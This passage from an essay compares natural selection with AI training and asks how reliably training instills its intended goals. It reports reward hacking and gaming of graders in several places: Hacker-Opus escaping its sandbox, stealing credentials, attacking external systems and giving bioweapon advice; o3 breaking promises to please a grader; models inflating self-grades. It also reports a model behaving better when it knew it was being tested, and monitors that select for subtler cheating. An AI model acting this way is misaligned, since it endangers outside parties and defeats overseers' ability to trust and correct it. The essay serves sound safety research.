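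Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think such accounts are overstated. They measured how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data, according to the original model's internal activity. Answers to less similar questions were less harmful, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. (They averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, so the link is weaker for single questions.) A model they simply instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

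They also found that different data sets do not always strengthen the same thing. In one model, the misalignment that followed training on insecure code was associated with a direction in internal activity. Removing that direction from a version trained on bad medical advice raised its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical version's own direction reduced them to 1.3%.

Together, these experiments make it likely that fine-tuning works partly by strengthening concepts a model already has. The effect is uneven, and the model does not act like a villain in every situation. The researchers in Betley's original experiment trained for insecure code and were not trying to select a malicious character, but the model's behavior changed much more broadly. The experiment therefore shows that behavior can attach to a concept with little training, but it is poor evidence that developers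 can choose the concept.

### Knowing a concept and caring about it

A biologist can define inclusive fitness without wanting it, and *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that an AI could understand honesty without being motivated by it. MIRI's defenders say MIRI never expected a superintelligent AI to misunderstand human values, only not to care about them. One critic recalls that MIRI also used to treat specifying those values as a major problem in itself. If so, language models have made specifying values easier, because developers can now refer to concepts such as honesty without defining them.

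Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for their 2025 book, that the rest of the problem is still unsolved. They point out that ChatGPT will say not to encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them. In their view, a character such as the helpful assistant is a mask, and the important question is what drives the machinery that chooses between masks. They say nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue one particular concept out of all those it has.

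Emergent misalignment is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, that a concept has no influence on behavior until someone builds a separate motive for it. A modest amount of training changed how models behaved on questions far from the training data. But most of GPT-4o's answers stayed harmless, and Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment with 35 training steps on secure code. A robust goal would presumably be harder to remove. The experiments therefore show that training can connect a concept to behavior, but not that it can make the concept a lasting inner goal.

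The same mechanism might work for good concepts. Qureshi says, in introducing an interview with Betley's coauthor Owain Evans, that narrow training in good behavior could also spread. Evans considers today's chatbots a success for existing methods but too unreliable for much higher stakes. In one of his examples, Anthropic's Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting when a user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the company was Google or OpenAI.

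Claude can surely explain why such a bias is dishonest, so the failure does not come from lacking the concept. Its training may have strengthened something close to honesty that differs from honesty in cases like this one. Picking one concept out of a million takes only about 20 bits of information, but developers can distinguish honesty from its close substitutes only with examples in which they lead to different answers.

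## Which features of natural selection have a counterpart in AI training?

Developers can write examples that separate honesty from traits that resemble it, and reward the honest answers. Nobody did anything like this for our ancestors, because natural selection does not plan ahead. Selection and AI training also differ in what they adjust, how much information each step can provide, and whether anyone can correct the result. People cite these differences both when they treat the human case as a warning about AI and when they dismiss it.

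### A genome that builds a learner

Gradient descent adjusts an AI system's internal numbers, called weights, while natural selection adjusts a genome, which builds a brain that then does its own learning. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks differences like this make evolution a bad analogy for AI.

If a brain updates itself twice a second, as Pope supposes, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the genome once. Selection provides circuits that make sugar pleasant and injuries painful, but it cannot correct a child who learns something that will lower its fitness. On this view, modern people are new learners who grew up in the modern environment, so comparing them with their ancestors is like comparing two AI systems trained on different data, not like watching one trained system fail off-distribution.

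This is a good reply to the idea that contraception broke an attachment to fitness that people once had, but people whose surroundings never changed did not want fitness either. Pope can answer that their inherited reward circuits contained nothing for fitness itself. That is true, but it leaves open whether AI training could have a similar gap. An AI system's weights also usually stay fixed after deployment, so it is closer than a modern human to a mind that finished learning before it entered a new environment.

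Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, does not find Pope's argument very reassuring. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he points out that if people's goals depend on the details of their upbringing, an AI's goals will depend on the details of its training, and developers keep changing those details as they build more capable systems. He also argues that the human case has to count as some evidence, because we would have taken it as good news about AI if people had turned out to strive consciously for genetic fitness.

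How much the human case counts as evidence depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that optimization in general fails to instill its criterion, and suppose this hypothesis makes the human outcome certain. If selection's two-level process would have produced the same outcome even if the hypothesis were false, as Pope believes, the probability stays at 50%. If the process had only a 50% chance of producing it in that case, the probability rises to 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 67%.

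Another critic disputes Pope's premise that only genes carry information from one generation to the next. Young animals also imitate their parents, inherit microbes from them and grow up in surroundings their parents have altered, such as beaver ponds. In two areas of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which could support a great deal of imitation. This objection weakens Pope's claim that human abilities grew so suddenly because culture finally let people pass on what they had learned. It matters less for the question of goals, since a parent who passes on a skill is not trying to instill a desire for fitness.

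### What each step can teach

The human genome has about three billion positions with four possible letters at each, so it can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky and Soares give this figure in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website for their 2025 book, and note that much of the genome is repetitive. They also say that selection could add only a handful of bits per generation to our ancestors' genomes.

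A simple calculation shows why the number is so small. If each couple has 16 children and two survive to have children of their own, selection keeps one child in eight, which amounts to three bits per generation. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, or 240,000 generations of 25 years, which gives a total of 90 kilobytes. The true limit may be higher, because sexual reproduction lets selection act on many genes at once, but it is still tiny by the standards of AI. Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

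Selection and gradient descent nevertheless have something in common. Suppose a parent has two offspring whose genomes differ from its own by small random changes *u* and *v*, and that the fitter one is slightly more likely to survive. If *g* is the direction in which fitness rises fastest, the first offspring survives with probability of about 1/2 + *k*(*u* − *v*)·*g*, where *k* measures the strength of selection. The average change from parent to survivor is then

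*k* E[(*u* − *v*)((*u* − *v*)·*g*)].

If the random changes favor no direction, this average points along *g*, the direction gradient descent would take. This suggests that the comparison between the two processes has a real basis, although the result requires a fixed measure of fitness and so does not cover cases like Hawks and Doves.

Gradient descent changes every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, whereas mutations are random, so less of each mutation is useful. With *n* numbers to adjust, only about 1/√*n* of a random change lies along the best direction, or about a millionth when *n* is a trillion.

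Pope argues that access to a system's internals is a major advantage for developers because an optimizer with that access controls the system better than one that can only test its behavior, even if the person using the optimizer knows nothing about how the system works.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. Genes could not encode a complete guide to faking friendship, so selection produced people who really cared about their friends, which was simpler. They explain human honesty similarly, saying that people had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to judge when lying was safe. Gradient descent can instill an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce a system that behaves like a friend in each situation without caring about anyone. They therefore think this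 greater capacity makes humanlike values less likely, even if developers trained AI systems in a copy of the ancestral environment.

Their argument shows that we can't count on kindness appearing in AI for the reasons it appeared in people. It is a less convincing reason to expect a collection of separate patterns. In experiments, training on insecure code made a model malicious in unrelated conversations, which suggests that gradient descent often changes something general, though unevenly. Developers can also train for honesty directly, without recreating the conditions that produced human friendship.

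Being able to pass a lot of information to a model is useful only if the feedback is informative. In pre-training, a language model gets feedback on each word or part of a word it predicts. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly give it one score at the end of a task. If an agent works on a program for hours and gets a pass-or-fail score, that score supplies at most one bit of information. This is closer to natural selection, in which a whole life is measured by the descendants it leaves, although developers can repeat the task thousands of times and get each result the same day.

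### Breeding dogs

AI developers choose what to reward and which tasks to set, whereas nobody chose inclusive fitness as the criterion for natural selection. Some people who write about AI therefore think selective breeding is a better comparison. Others prefer to compare training to learning within a human lifetime, because learning adjusts the brain itself.

| | What it adjusts | What decides which behavior succeeds |
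|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A genome | The surroundings |
| Selective breeding | A genome | The breeder |
| Learning in a human lifetime | Connections in a brain | Largely inherited reward circuits |
| AI training | Every weight | A score the developer designs |

Advocates of the breeding comparison find dogs fairly reassuring. They point out that dogs release the hormone oxytocin when they see human faces, have less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and in many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Breeders wanted animals that got along with people, and they mostly succeeded. It would be odd to call dogs a failure for not wanting as many descendants as possible. On this view, it is just as odd to judge an AI by whether it wants a high reward when its developers wanted it to be helpful.

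The comparison may be too pessimistic. Breeders have to wait for useful variants to appear. A language model also has a concept of what people want from a companion before anyone trains it to be helpful, whereas a dog's genome contains no such concept. Developers can also avoid rewarding things that the human brain rewards, such as humiliating a rival.

AI training can also keep rewarding the same thing, whereas the traits that natural selection favored kept changing. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala infers that AI systems should be much more likely than evolved creatures to do what their training selects for.

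But dogs are a limited test. A dog that likes human company does not necessarily want what is good for humans, and advocates of the comparison concede that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who played with them more. Unlike a dog, a capable AI system can also work out what its developers are looking for and pretend to have it. The developers' control over the reward helps only if they reward the behavior they want.

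### Running right and cheating on tests

The best-known early example of an AI system learning a proxy comes from a 2022 experiment with the video game CoinRun. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The two goals led to the same behavior throughout training, much as liking sweetness and wanting grandchildren would lead to the same eating habits in a forest without candy. Unlike natural selection, developers can remedy this by putting the coin in different places during training, but they have to notice the problem first.

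Reward hacking is a different failure, in which a system scores well without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might alter the tests that check its program. The criterion is faulty because it rewards something the developers did not want. Inclusive fitness did not have this fault, since natural selection never used a mistaken definition of it.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines an extreme case, in which a model's reward is the grade it gives itself. If its answer deserves 0.6, the model gets 0.6 for grading honestly and 1 for giving itself full marks. The models in the experiments did inflate their grades. Training strengthens whatever behavior scored highly, just as selection spreads a wasp's laying rule, so the models may have acquired a habit of giving high grades without wanting reward.

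In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether cheating in training leads to worse behavior elsewhere (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 tasks from the company's real training runs that they knew it could cheat on. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat and also did much more harmful things in simulations. It escaped from its sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it), stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside companies' computers to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader.

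In one simulation, Hacker-Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious file to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked the site, concluded that it seemed real, and attacked it anyway. The model the researchers started from never carried out unauthorized attacks, so the extra training is very probably the cause. But the researchers deliberately chose tasks that allowed cheating, so the experiment suggests what can happen when developers fail to prevent reward hacking, but not how often it happens.

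*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a smaller experiment with an open-source training environment and four or five training runs per condition, also found that reward hacking made models more misaligned in general. The effect was weaker when the researchers used "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to defy its developers. The researchers also tried to prevent the misalignment by training a model on made-up documents meant to give it certain beliefs. Tests suggested that it had acquired the beliefs, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned in general.

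The effect of inoculation prompting is hard to explain if behavior depends only on which actions earned rewards. The model is rewarded for cheating whether or not the prompt asks for it, but what it learns seems to depend on how it interprets the cheating. Natural selection had no counterpart to this, because there was no way to tell an ancestor why a trait was spreading.

### Finding and removing what went wrong

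Developers can examine an AI system before releasing it and retrain it if they find a problem, but they sometimes miss problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules, and is fixing or removing training environments that encourage misbehavior. Qi and colleagues likewise found it very hard to detect Hacker-Opus's misalignment with ordinary alignment tests.

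Trying to correct a problem can also hide it. Developers can use a monitor, often another AI model, to detect and penalize cheating. But cheating that the monitor misses still earns a reward, so training favors cheating that is harder to detect. Suppose a model cheats obviously in 20% of its attempts and subtly in 1%, and the monitor catches only the obvious kind. Training will make the obvious cheating less common but may make the subtle cheating more common.

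Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, let a model learn from cheating that a monitor detected, but only by changing a separate set of weights, which they deleted after training. This could remove even kinds of cheating the monitor could not detect, presumably because these relied on some of the same weights. The researchers tested the method only on small models with simple monitors. Still, it shows that developers can store one lesson separately from the others and discard it later, which selection has no way to do.

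### Models that pursue the grade itself

An agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin is easy to correct once someone thinks of moving the coin. A model that tries to work out which answers will score well is much harder to correct. If developers penalize it for misbehaving in one situation, it may learn only that this situation is scored differently than it had assumed.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They studied several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned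 about this and answered 4.

A more suspicious model might recognize such text as a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the researchers therefore changed what models believed, by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers coding style *f* while users prefer the alternative. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

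(rate of *f* when the grader prefers it and users do not) − (rate of *f* when users prefer it and the grader does not).

The measure is zero if both copies use *f* equally often, 1 if the model always sides with the grader, and −1 if it always sides with users. The grader and the users must want different things, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a user, a grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

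They then applied the method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without using it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
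|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while their preferences between users, developers and a fictional European law changed much less. These were unreleased versions without safety training, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The results show that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but they don't measure how much of it remains in the models people use.

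This is almost the reverse of what happened with inclusive fitness. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behavior when it learned that something new led to a better grade, whereas few men become sperm donors when they learn that it could give them more descendants. Training seems to have instilled something close to the criterion the model was trained on, and item 16 of MIRI's list gives little reason to expect that.

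One likely reason is that the model had already learned in pre-training what graders and tests are, whereas our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness. Its scores also arrived often and came from many different tasks, and trying to please the grader works in all of them.

A model that pursued only reward would still not be what its developers wanted. They use reward as a proxy for honest and competent work, so training can go wrong either because the reward fails to capture what they want or because the model learns to pursue something other than the reward. Evolution had no designer, so a creature that wanted only inclusive fitness would have met the only standard there was. In AI training, if a grader's scores match its designers' judgment on 99 tasks out of 100, a perfect reward-seeker will do the wrong thing on the hundredth, and training will reward it for this. It also has no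 particular reason to behave well where it expects no grade.

Hacker-Opus fits this description only partly. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, but it appeared aligned in tests where there was no clear grader and it had nothing to gain by misbehaving. Earlier training may have left it with other motives, or it may have guessed that it was being graded for good behavior.

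Reward-seeking can also take several forms, much as biologists can count fitness by the lifetime or by the year. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses the term "fitness-seekers" for AI systems that pursue success in training or something closely tied to it. One kind seeks the highest total reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another seeks the highest return for its current action. Return is the sum of future rewards, *r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …, where a *γ* below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

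Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and an action loses half a point now but gains a full point ten steps later. The action raises the episode's total by 0.5 but lowers the return, because the later point is discounted to 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. A system that maximizes the total would take the action, and one that maximizes the return would not. If the only reward comes at the end and *γ* is 1, the two systems behave identically in training, so the developers could not tell which one they had.

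A third kind wants to keep influencing what the AI does after release, and will give up reward if necessary. This is the closest counterpart to an animal that wants to spread its genes. Redwood Research thinks it could arise when developers try to remove the other kinds. They might notice a reward-seeker by honestly offering it control of its own reward in a sealed environment, which it would have good reason to accept. A system that wanted lasting influence would refuse, because accepting might prevent its release. If developers kept discarding the systems that accepted, they might end up with one that knew to refuse.

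Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers plausible partly because they have one simple goal that applies in every situation. They also don't need the extra step of a "schemer", which seeks reward only to protect some long-term goal. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* concludes that reinforcement learning most favors systems that care only about the current episode. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to be less drawn to simple solutions than natural selection was, so they have less reason to predict a single goal of this kind. Redwood Research's later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes misalignment in current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking, which would be safer in many ways than scheming.

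Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when it was told about a test. On a task designed to tempt it, the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, it cheated in 7%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of attempts without that line and 53% with it.

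peralice calls these results very tentative, and they have more than one explanation. Fable 5.2 may have cheated less because it wanted a good result on the benchmark, or because the added line made it clearer that cheating was not allowed. To tell these apart, one would have to make the model believe that the benchmark rewarded cheating while its developers still wanted honest work.

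## Does description length predict how hard a target is to hit?

Natural selection missed a target that Yudkowsky calls very simple. If the target really was simple, then a short description is not enough to make a target easy to hit. A longer description could still make a target harder to hit. Similarly, a light box is hard to lift when it is bolted to the floor, but that is no reason to think weight makes no difference. Finding out would require comparing boxes of different weights that are all bolted down, or all loose.

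Yudkowsky and Soares infer from natural selection's failure to hit a simple target that developers are even more likely to miss a complex one. That follows if whatever caused the failure also operates in AI training, and if targets with longer descriptions are harder to hit. The failure isn't evidence for either assumption. If natural selection missed because ancestral feedback could not distinguish wanting fitness from wanting food and sex, developers with better feedback might hit a target with a much longer description.

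One target of one length can't show how difficulty changes with length, so selection's failure to instill inclusive fitness also doesn't show that the two are unrelated. Evidence about how they relate has to come from other cases. If fitness was actually a long target for genes to specify, the failure fits the small-target argument, but Yudkowsky and Soares can no longer say that selection missed *even* a simple target. If the cause was peculiar to selection, the failure has no bearing on length.

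### Evolution and neural networks both favor simple outcomes

There is good evidence that some searches more easily find targets with short descriptions. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues simulated the evolution of shapes made of square tiles. A 384-bit genome determined which tile edges stuck together. All 13,079,255 shapes with exactly 16 tiles had the same, maximum fitness, so selection could not favor one over another. Yet the 17 most symmetric, just over a millionth of the total, made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population.

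A symmetric shape needs fewer kinds of sticky edge, so more genomes encode it and random mutations produce it more often. Johnston and colleagues compare this to monkeys typing at random. On a keyboard with *M* keys, a monkey types a particular string of 1,000 digits with probability 1/*M*<sup>1000</sup>. If the string is 01 repeated 500 times, a program of 21 characters can print it, and the monkey types that program with probability 1/*M*<sup>21</sup>.

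Real molecules show a similar pattern. An RNA strand of 30 letters can fold in about three million ways, but Johnston and colleagues found only 17,603 of these in a database of natural RNA, and simpler folds were much more common. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias toward simplicity in Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", branching figures that a computer draws from a few genes.

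It is doubtful how far this bias extends to desires. Johnston and colleagues warn that it may be weak for traits that many genes affect, and motivation is almost certainly such a trait. They also measured simplicity by what a genome has to build, such as the number of kinds of sticky edge, rather than by the length of an English definition.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a comparable bias in neural networks. They studied rules that answer yes or no to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. There are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> such rules. They measured a rule's complexity by how far its list of answers could be compressed. When they gave a network random weights, the probability that it followed a particular rule fell roughly exponentially with the rule's complexity.

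They then trained networks on the answers to 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. Networks made few errors when the target rule was simple and many when it was complex, and they typically learned a rule simpler than the target. Networks that started with more widely spread weights had a weaker bias and did much worse on simple targets, which suggests that the bias was responsible for the good results. The researchers saw similar patterns with two standard sets of images.

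Length therefore matters. In these networks, each extra bit of complexity roughly halves a rule's probability before training, as in the small-target argument. But training also supplies evidence, which can change that probability.

### How much feedback makes up for length?

Mingard and colleagues predict what a network will learn by multiplying each rule's initial probability by the probability that it fits the training examples. We can use their method to compare a target with a shorter proxy. Suppose the proxy is *d* bits shorter, so it starts out 2<sup>*d*</sup> times as likely, and that it gives the wrong answer in a fraction *ε* of cases. It fits *m* random examples with probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>, while the target always fits. The target becomes the more likely of the two when 2<sup>*d*</sup>(1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup> < 1, or

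*m* > *d* ln 2 / (−ln(1 − *ε*)) ≈ 0.69*d*/*ε*.

The table gives the approximate number of examples needed.

| Proxy is shorter by | Wrong in 10% of cases | Wrong in 1% | Wrong in 0.1% | Never wrong in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 130 | 1,400 | 14,000 | No number is enough |
| 40 bits | 260 | 2,800 | 28,000 | No number is enough |

The number of examples needed doubles if the difference in length doubles or if the proxy fails half as often. A target 1,000 bits longer than its proxy would need about 69,000 examples if the proxy failed in 1% of them, which is few by the standards of AI training. Our ancestors' drives were probably shorter for genes to specify than a desire for fitness, and they almost never led to worse behavior than that desire would have, so their case belongs near the last column.

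A learner might still acquire a nearly correct target, because the last few details of a long goal often matter only in rare situations. Soares argues that such small differences grow once an AI optimizes hard, since different standards tend to diverge most on extreme outcomes. Turner replies that this seems to prove too much, because it would imply that Turner could not trust a copy of Turner that differed only in valuing coffee at $40 a month. The reply is convincing for an added taste like coffee, but not for a missing detail such as Arbital's requirement that somebody be conscious.

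The calculation also assumes that training can find the target once the examples favor it. For some targets it can't.

### A 33-bit target that gradient descent can hardly find

In the parity problem, a learner sees rows of random bits. Each row has a label, odd or even, that depends on the number of ones in certain positions, and the learner has to work out which positions matter. If 10 positions out of 50 matter, there are 10,272,278,170 possible sets, so naming the right set takes about 33 bits, roughly the information in four typed characters.

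The target is hard to find because a partly correct guess earns no partial credit. A guess with nine positions right and one wrong matches the labels exactly half the time, the same as a guess with every position wrong. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains what this means for a learner that makes "statistical queries". Each query returns the approximate average of some quantity over all rows, never a single row, much as gradient descent works from an average over many examples.

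If the answers are coarse, each query can test only a few of the sets, so the learner needs on the order of ten billion queries. An answer accurate to one thousandth can test up to about a million sets, which could lower the minimum to about 10,000 queries, but estimating an average that precisely takes about a million rows.

A learner that can examine single rows has a much easier task if all the labels are correct. It can use Gaussian elimination, a method for solving simultaneous equations that is often taught at school. Take three positions, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if the position counts and 0 if it doesn't. If the row 110 is odd, then *a* + *b* is odd. If 011 is odd, then *b* + *c* is odd. If 111 is even, then *a* + *b* + *c* is even. The first and third equations imply that *c* is 1, so *b* is 0 and *a* is 1. With 50 positions, 50 independent equations are enough, and fewer than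 100 random rows will almost always supply them.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved that when a target comes from a large family of parities, the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target, for any network architecture. In their experiment, networks stopped doing better than chance at around 30 bits, although they were large enough to represent the answer. Barak and colleagues found that gradient descent does solve small cases, with inputs of up to 30 bits and a parity that depends on at most four of them. The number of training steps rises steeply with the number of bits the parity depends on, and performance doesn't visibly improve for most of the training.

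This kind of target is hard to learn even without the 33 bits that name the set. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied the case where every position counts, so there is no set to name and the whole target is "Is the number of ones odd?" They proved that a standard network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with some added noise, still needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of input bits.

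Shoshani and Shamir stress that any such result depends on the learner, since a program that already contains the answer learns it trivially. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, showed that gradient descent can learn parities in a reasonable time from carefully chosen starting weights that are the same for every target parity. According to *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025), gradients are similarly uninformative for any large family of nearly unrelated targets, unless someone carefully tunes the training inputs.

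A long target can be easy to hit if there is feedback on each part. A lock with 1,000 switches that clicks whenever a switch is in the right position takes at most 1,000 flips to open, but a lock with 33 switches that gives no sign until all of them are right could take 8.6 billion tries. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed something similar by training networks on pictures of sloping lines to judge whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. Networks that got feedback only on the final answer made no progress in 20,000 steps once there were enough pictures, while those that also got feedback on each line did far better in 2,500.

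An ancestor who cared slightly more about her descendants might have had slightly more of them, so inclusive fitness is not much like parity, where a partly correct solution does no better than chance. Building the concept is more like parity, because half of the machinery for representing descendants would probably have been useless.

### Proxies that the learner finds first

For real goals, the main obstacle is usually an easier rule that earns almost the same score. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks to learn a parity function while a simpler parity, the proxy, matched the label most of the time. They varied the proxy's complexity and how often it matched. Networks took longer to learn the real target when the proxy was simpler. They also took longer when it was more reliable, but the difference was small until reliability passed a threshold, after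 which learning became much slower.

Even when the proxy was right 99% of the time, the networks eventually learned the target perfectly. But separate groups of neurons handled the proxy and the target, and the proxy's group remained afterward.

A more complex target can also make a network more likely to rely on a proxy. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) found that a network of fixed size relied more on a misleading feature as the real task became more complex, while larger networks relied on it less. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long gone unsolved, because such solutions probably depend on superficial features of the training data. The target's description length therefore matters here, but its effect depends partly on the size of the network.

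Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a result that does not depend on the length of the target's description. In their example, a mouse should find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in one corner. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average reward is within *ε* of the best possible. If the cheese is elsewhere in at most a fraction *ε* of the mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner meets that standard, however long the description of the intended goal.

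Their remedy is to keep training the mouse on the mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese will soon face mazes with the cheese somewhere else. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents the failure. In experiments, existing versions reduced the failure but did not always eliminate it. The remedy requires developers to have a reliable reward for these unusual cases, and it is much easier to reliably reward finding cheese than to reliably reward honesty.

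A target is also easier to hit if the learner already has a concept of it. Fine-tuning probably made GPT-4o malicious so easily because the model already had the concept of a malicious character, even though a full description of that concept would be very long.

### How much should the miss change anyone's mind?

We can estimate how far the miss should shift someone's beliefs. Suppose they start with five hypotheses that they consider equally likely. The chances of a miss given below are only illustrative.

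| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a miss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short targets are easy, and fitness was short for selection | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Optimizers rarely instill their criterion, and long targets are harder still | 20% | 95% | 26% |
| Difficulty depends on feedback and not on length | 20% | 90% | 24% |
| Length matters, but fitness was long for selection | 20% | 90% | 24% |
| Selection lacked means that AI developers have | 20% | 85% | 23% |

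The miss almost eliminates the first hypothesis but hardly distinguishes the other four, because it was likely under each of them. Evidence that is more likely under some of the four than others can distinguish them much better. For example, the late o3 checkpoint usually did what it believed its grader wanted. If such a result had a 30% chance under the second hypothesis and a 60% chance under the last, it would move the odds between them from slightly favoring the second to about 1.8 to 1 in favor of the last.

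One writer on AI risk tentatively doubts that natural selection's failure to instill inclusive fitness as a goal is any reason for concern. If people had cared only about preserving their genes, we might expect AI systems to care only about preserving their own weights, which would give them obvious reasons to resist their developers. It therefore seems backward to be alarmed that people care about other things. The writer adds that selection did instill some useful aversions. On high-end estimates, there may have been one killing for every four of our ancestors, yet most people today find it very hard to kill anyone, although the aversion is weaker for unfamiliar methods such as drone strikes.

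Mowshowitz, by contrast, would have counted people striving for genetic fitness as good news about AI. The two disagree about what in AI corresponds to gene copies. If it is the training objective, people who wanted fitness would have been evidence that developers can instill the objective they choose. If it is the survival of the AI's own weights, they would have been evidence that training produces systems that try to preserve themselves. Both comparisons are reasonable, so it isn't clear whether the human case should make us more or less optimistic about AI.

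A common reply is that we should take even weak evidence from human evolution seriously, because it is the only known case of an optimizer producing general intelligence. That is a good reason not to ignore it, but being the only case does not make it more informative about which hypothesis is right. The reply has also become weaker since 2022, because researchers can now test directly what capable AI systems have learned to pursue. Another respondent defends the worry without relying on the human case. Their argument, which also appears in item 21 of MIRI's list, is that many goals fit the same behavior in training. Someone who already accepts this argument learns little more from human evolution.

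### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test the hypotheses by independently varying the description length of a target and the reliability of its proxy. Qiu and colleagues come closest to this, but they mainly varied the proxy. Parity is also a poor target for this test because it is hard for reasons other than length.

Suppose simulated agents collect objects of 64 kinds, which differ in six two-valued features, such as striped or plain. Half of the kinds earn a point. In the short version, these are the striped kinds, and specifying that rule takes about four bits because there are 12 rules of this type. In the long version, they are an arbitrary 32 kinds, which take about 61 bits to specify. In both versions, a glow marks the objects that earn a point, and the researchers vary how often it is misleading, from never to 10% of the time. They then make the glow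 random and record whether the agents still collect the right objects.

Two further changes would test the remaining hypotheses. Some agents could first learn a name for the arbitrary group in an unrelated task, so that they already have the concept. Others could evolve by mutation and selection instead of learning by gradient descent. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when the glow is occasionally misleading.

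| Hypothesis | Longer target | Agent already has the concept | Mutation and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizers rarely instill their criterion, and long targets are harder still | More misses | Still many misses | Many misses, as with gradient descent |
| Difficulty depends on feedback and not on length | No change | No change | Same dependence on the glow |
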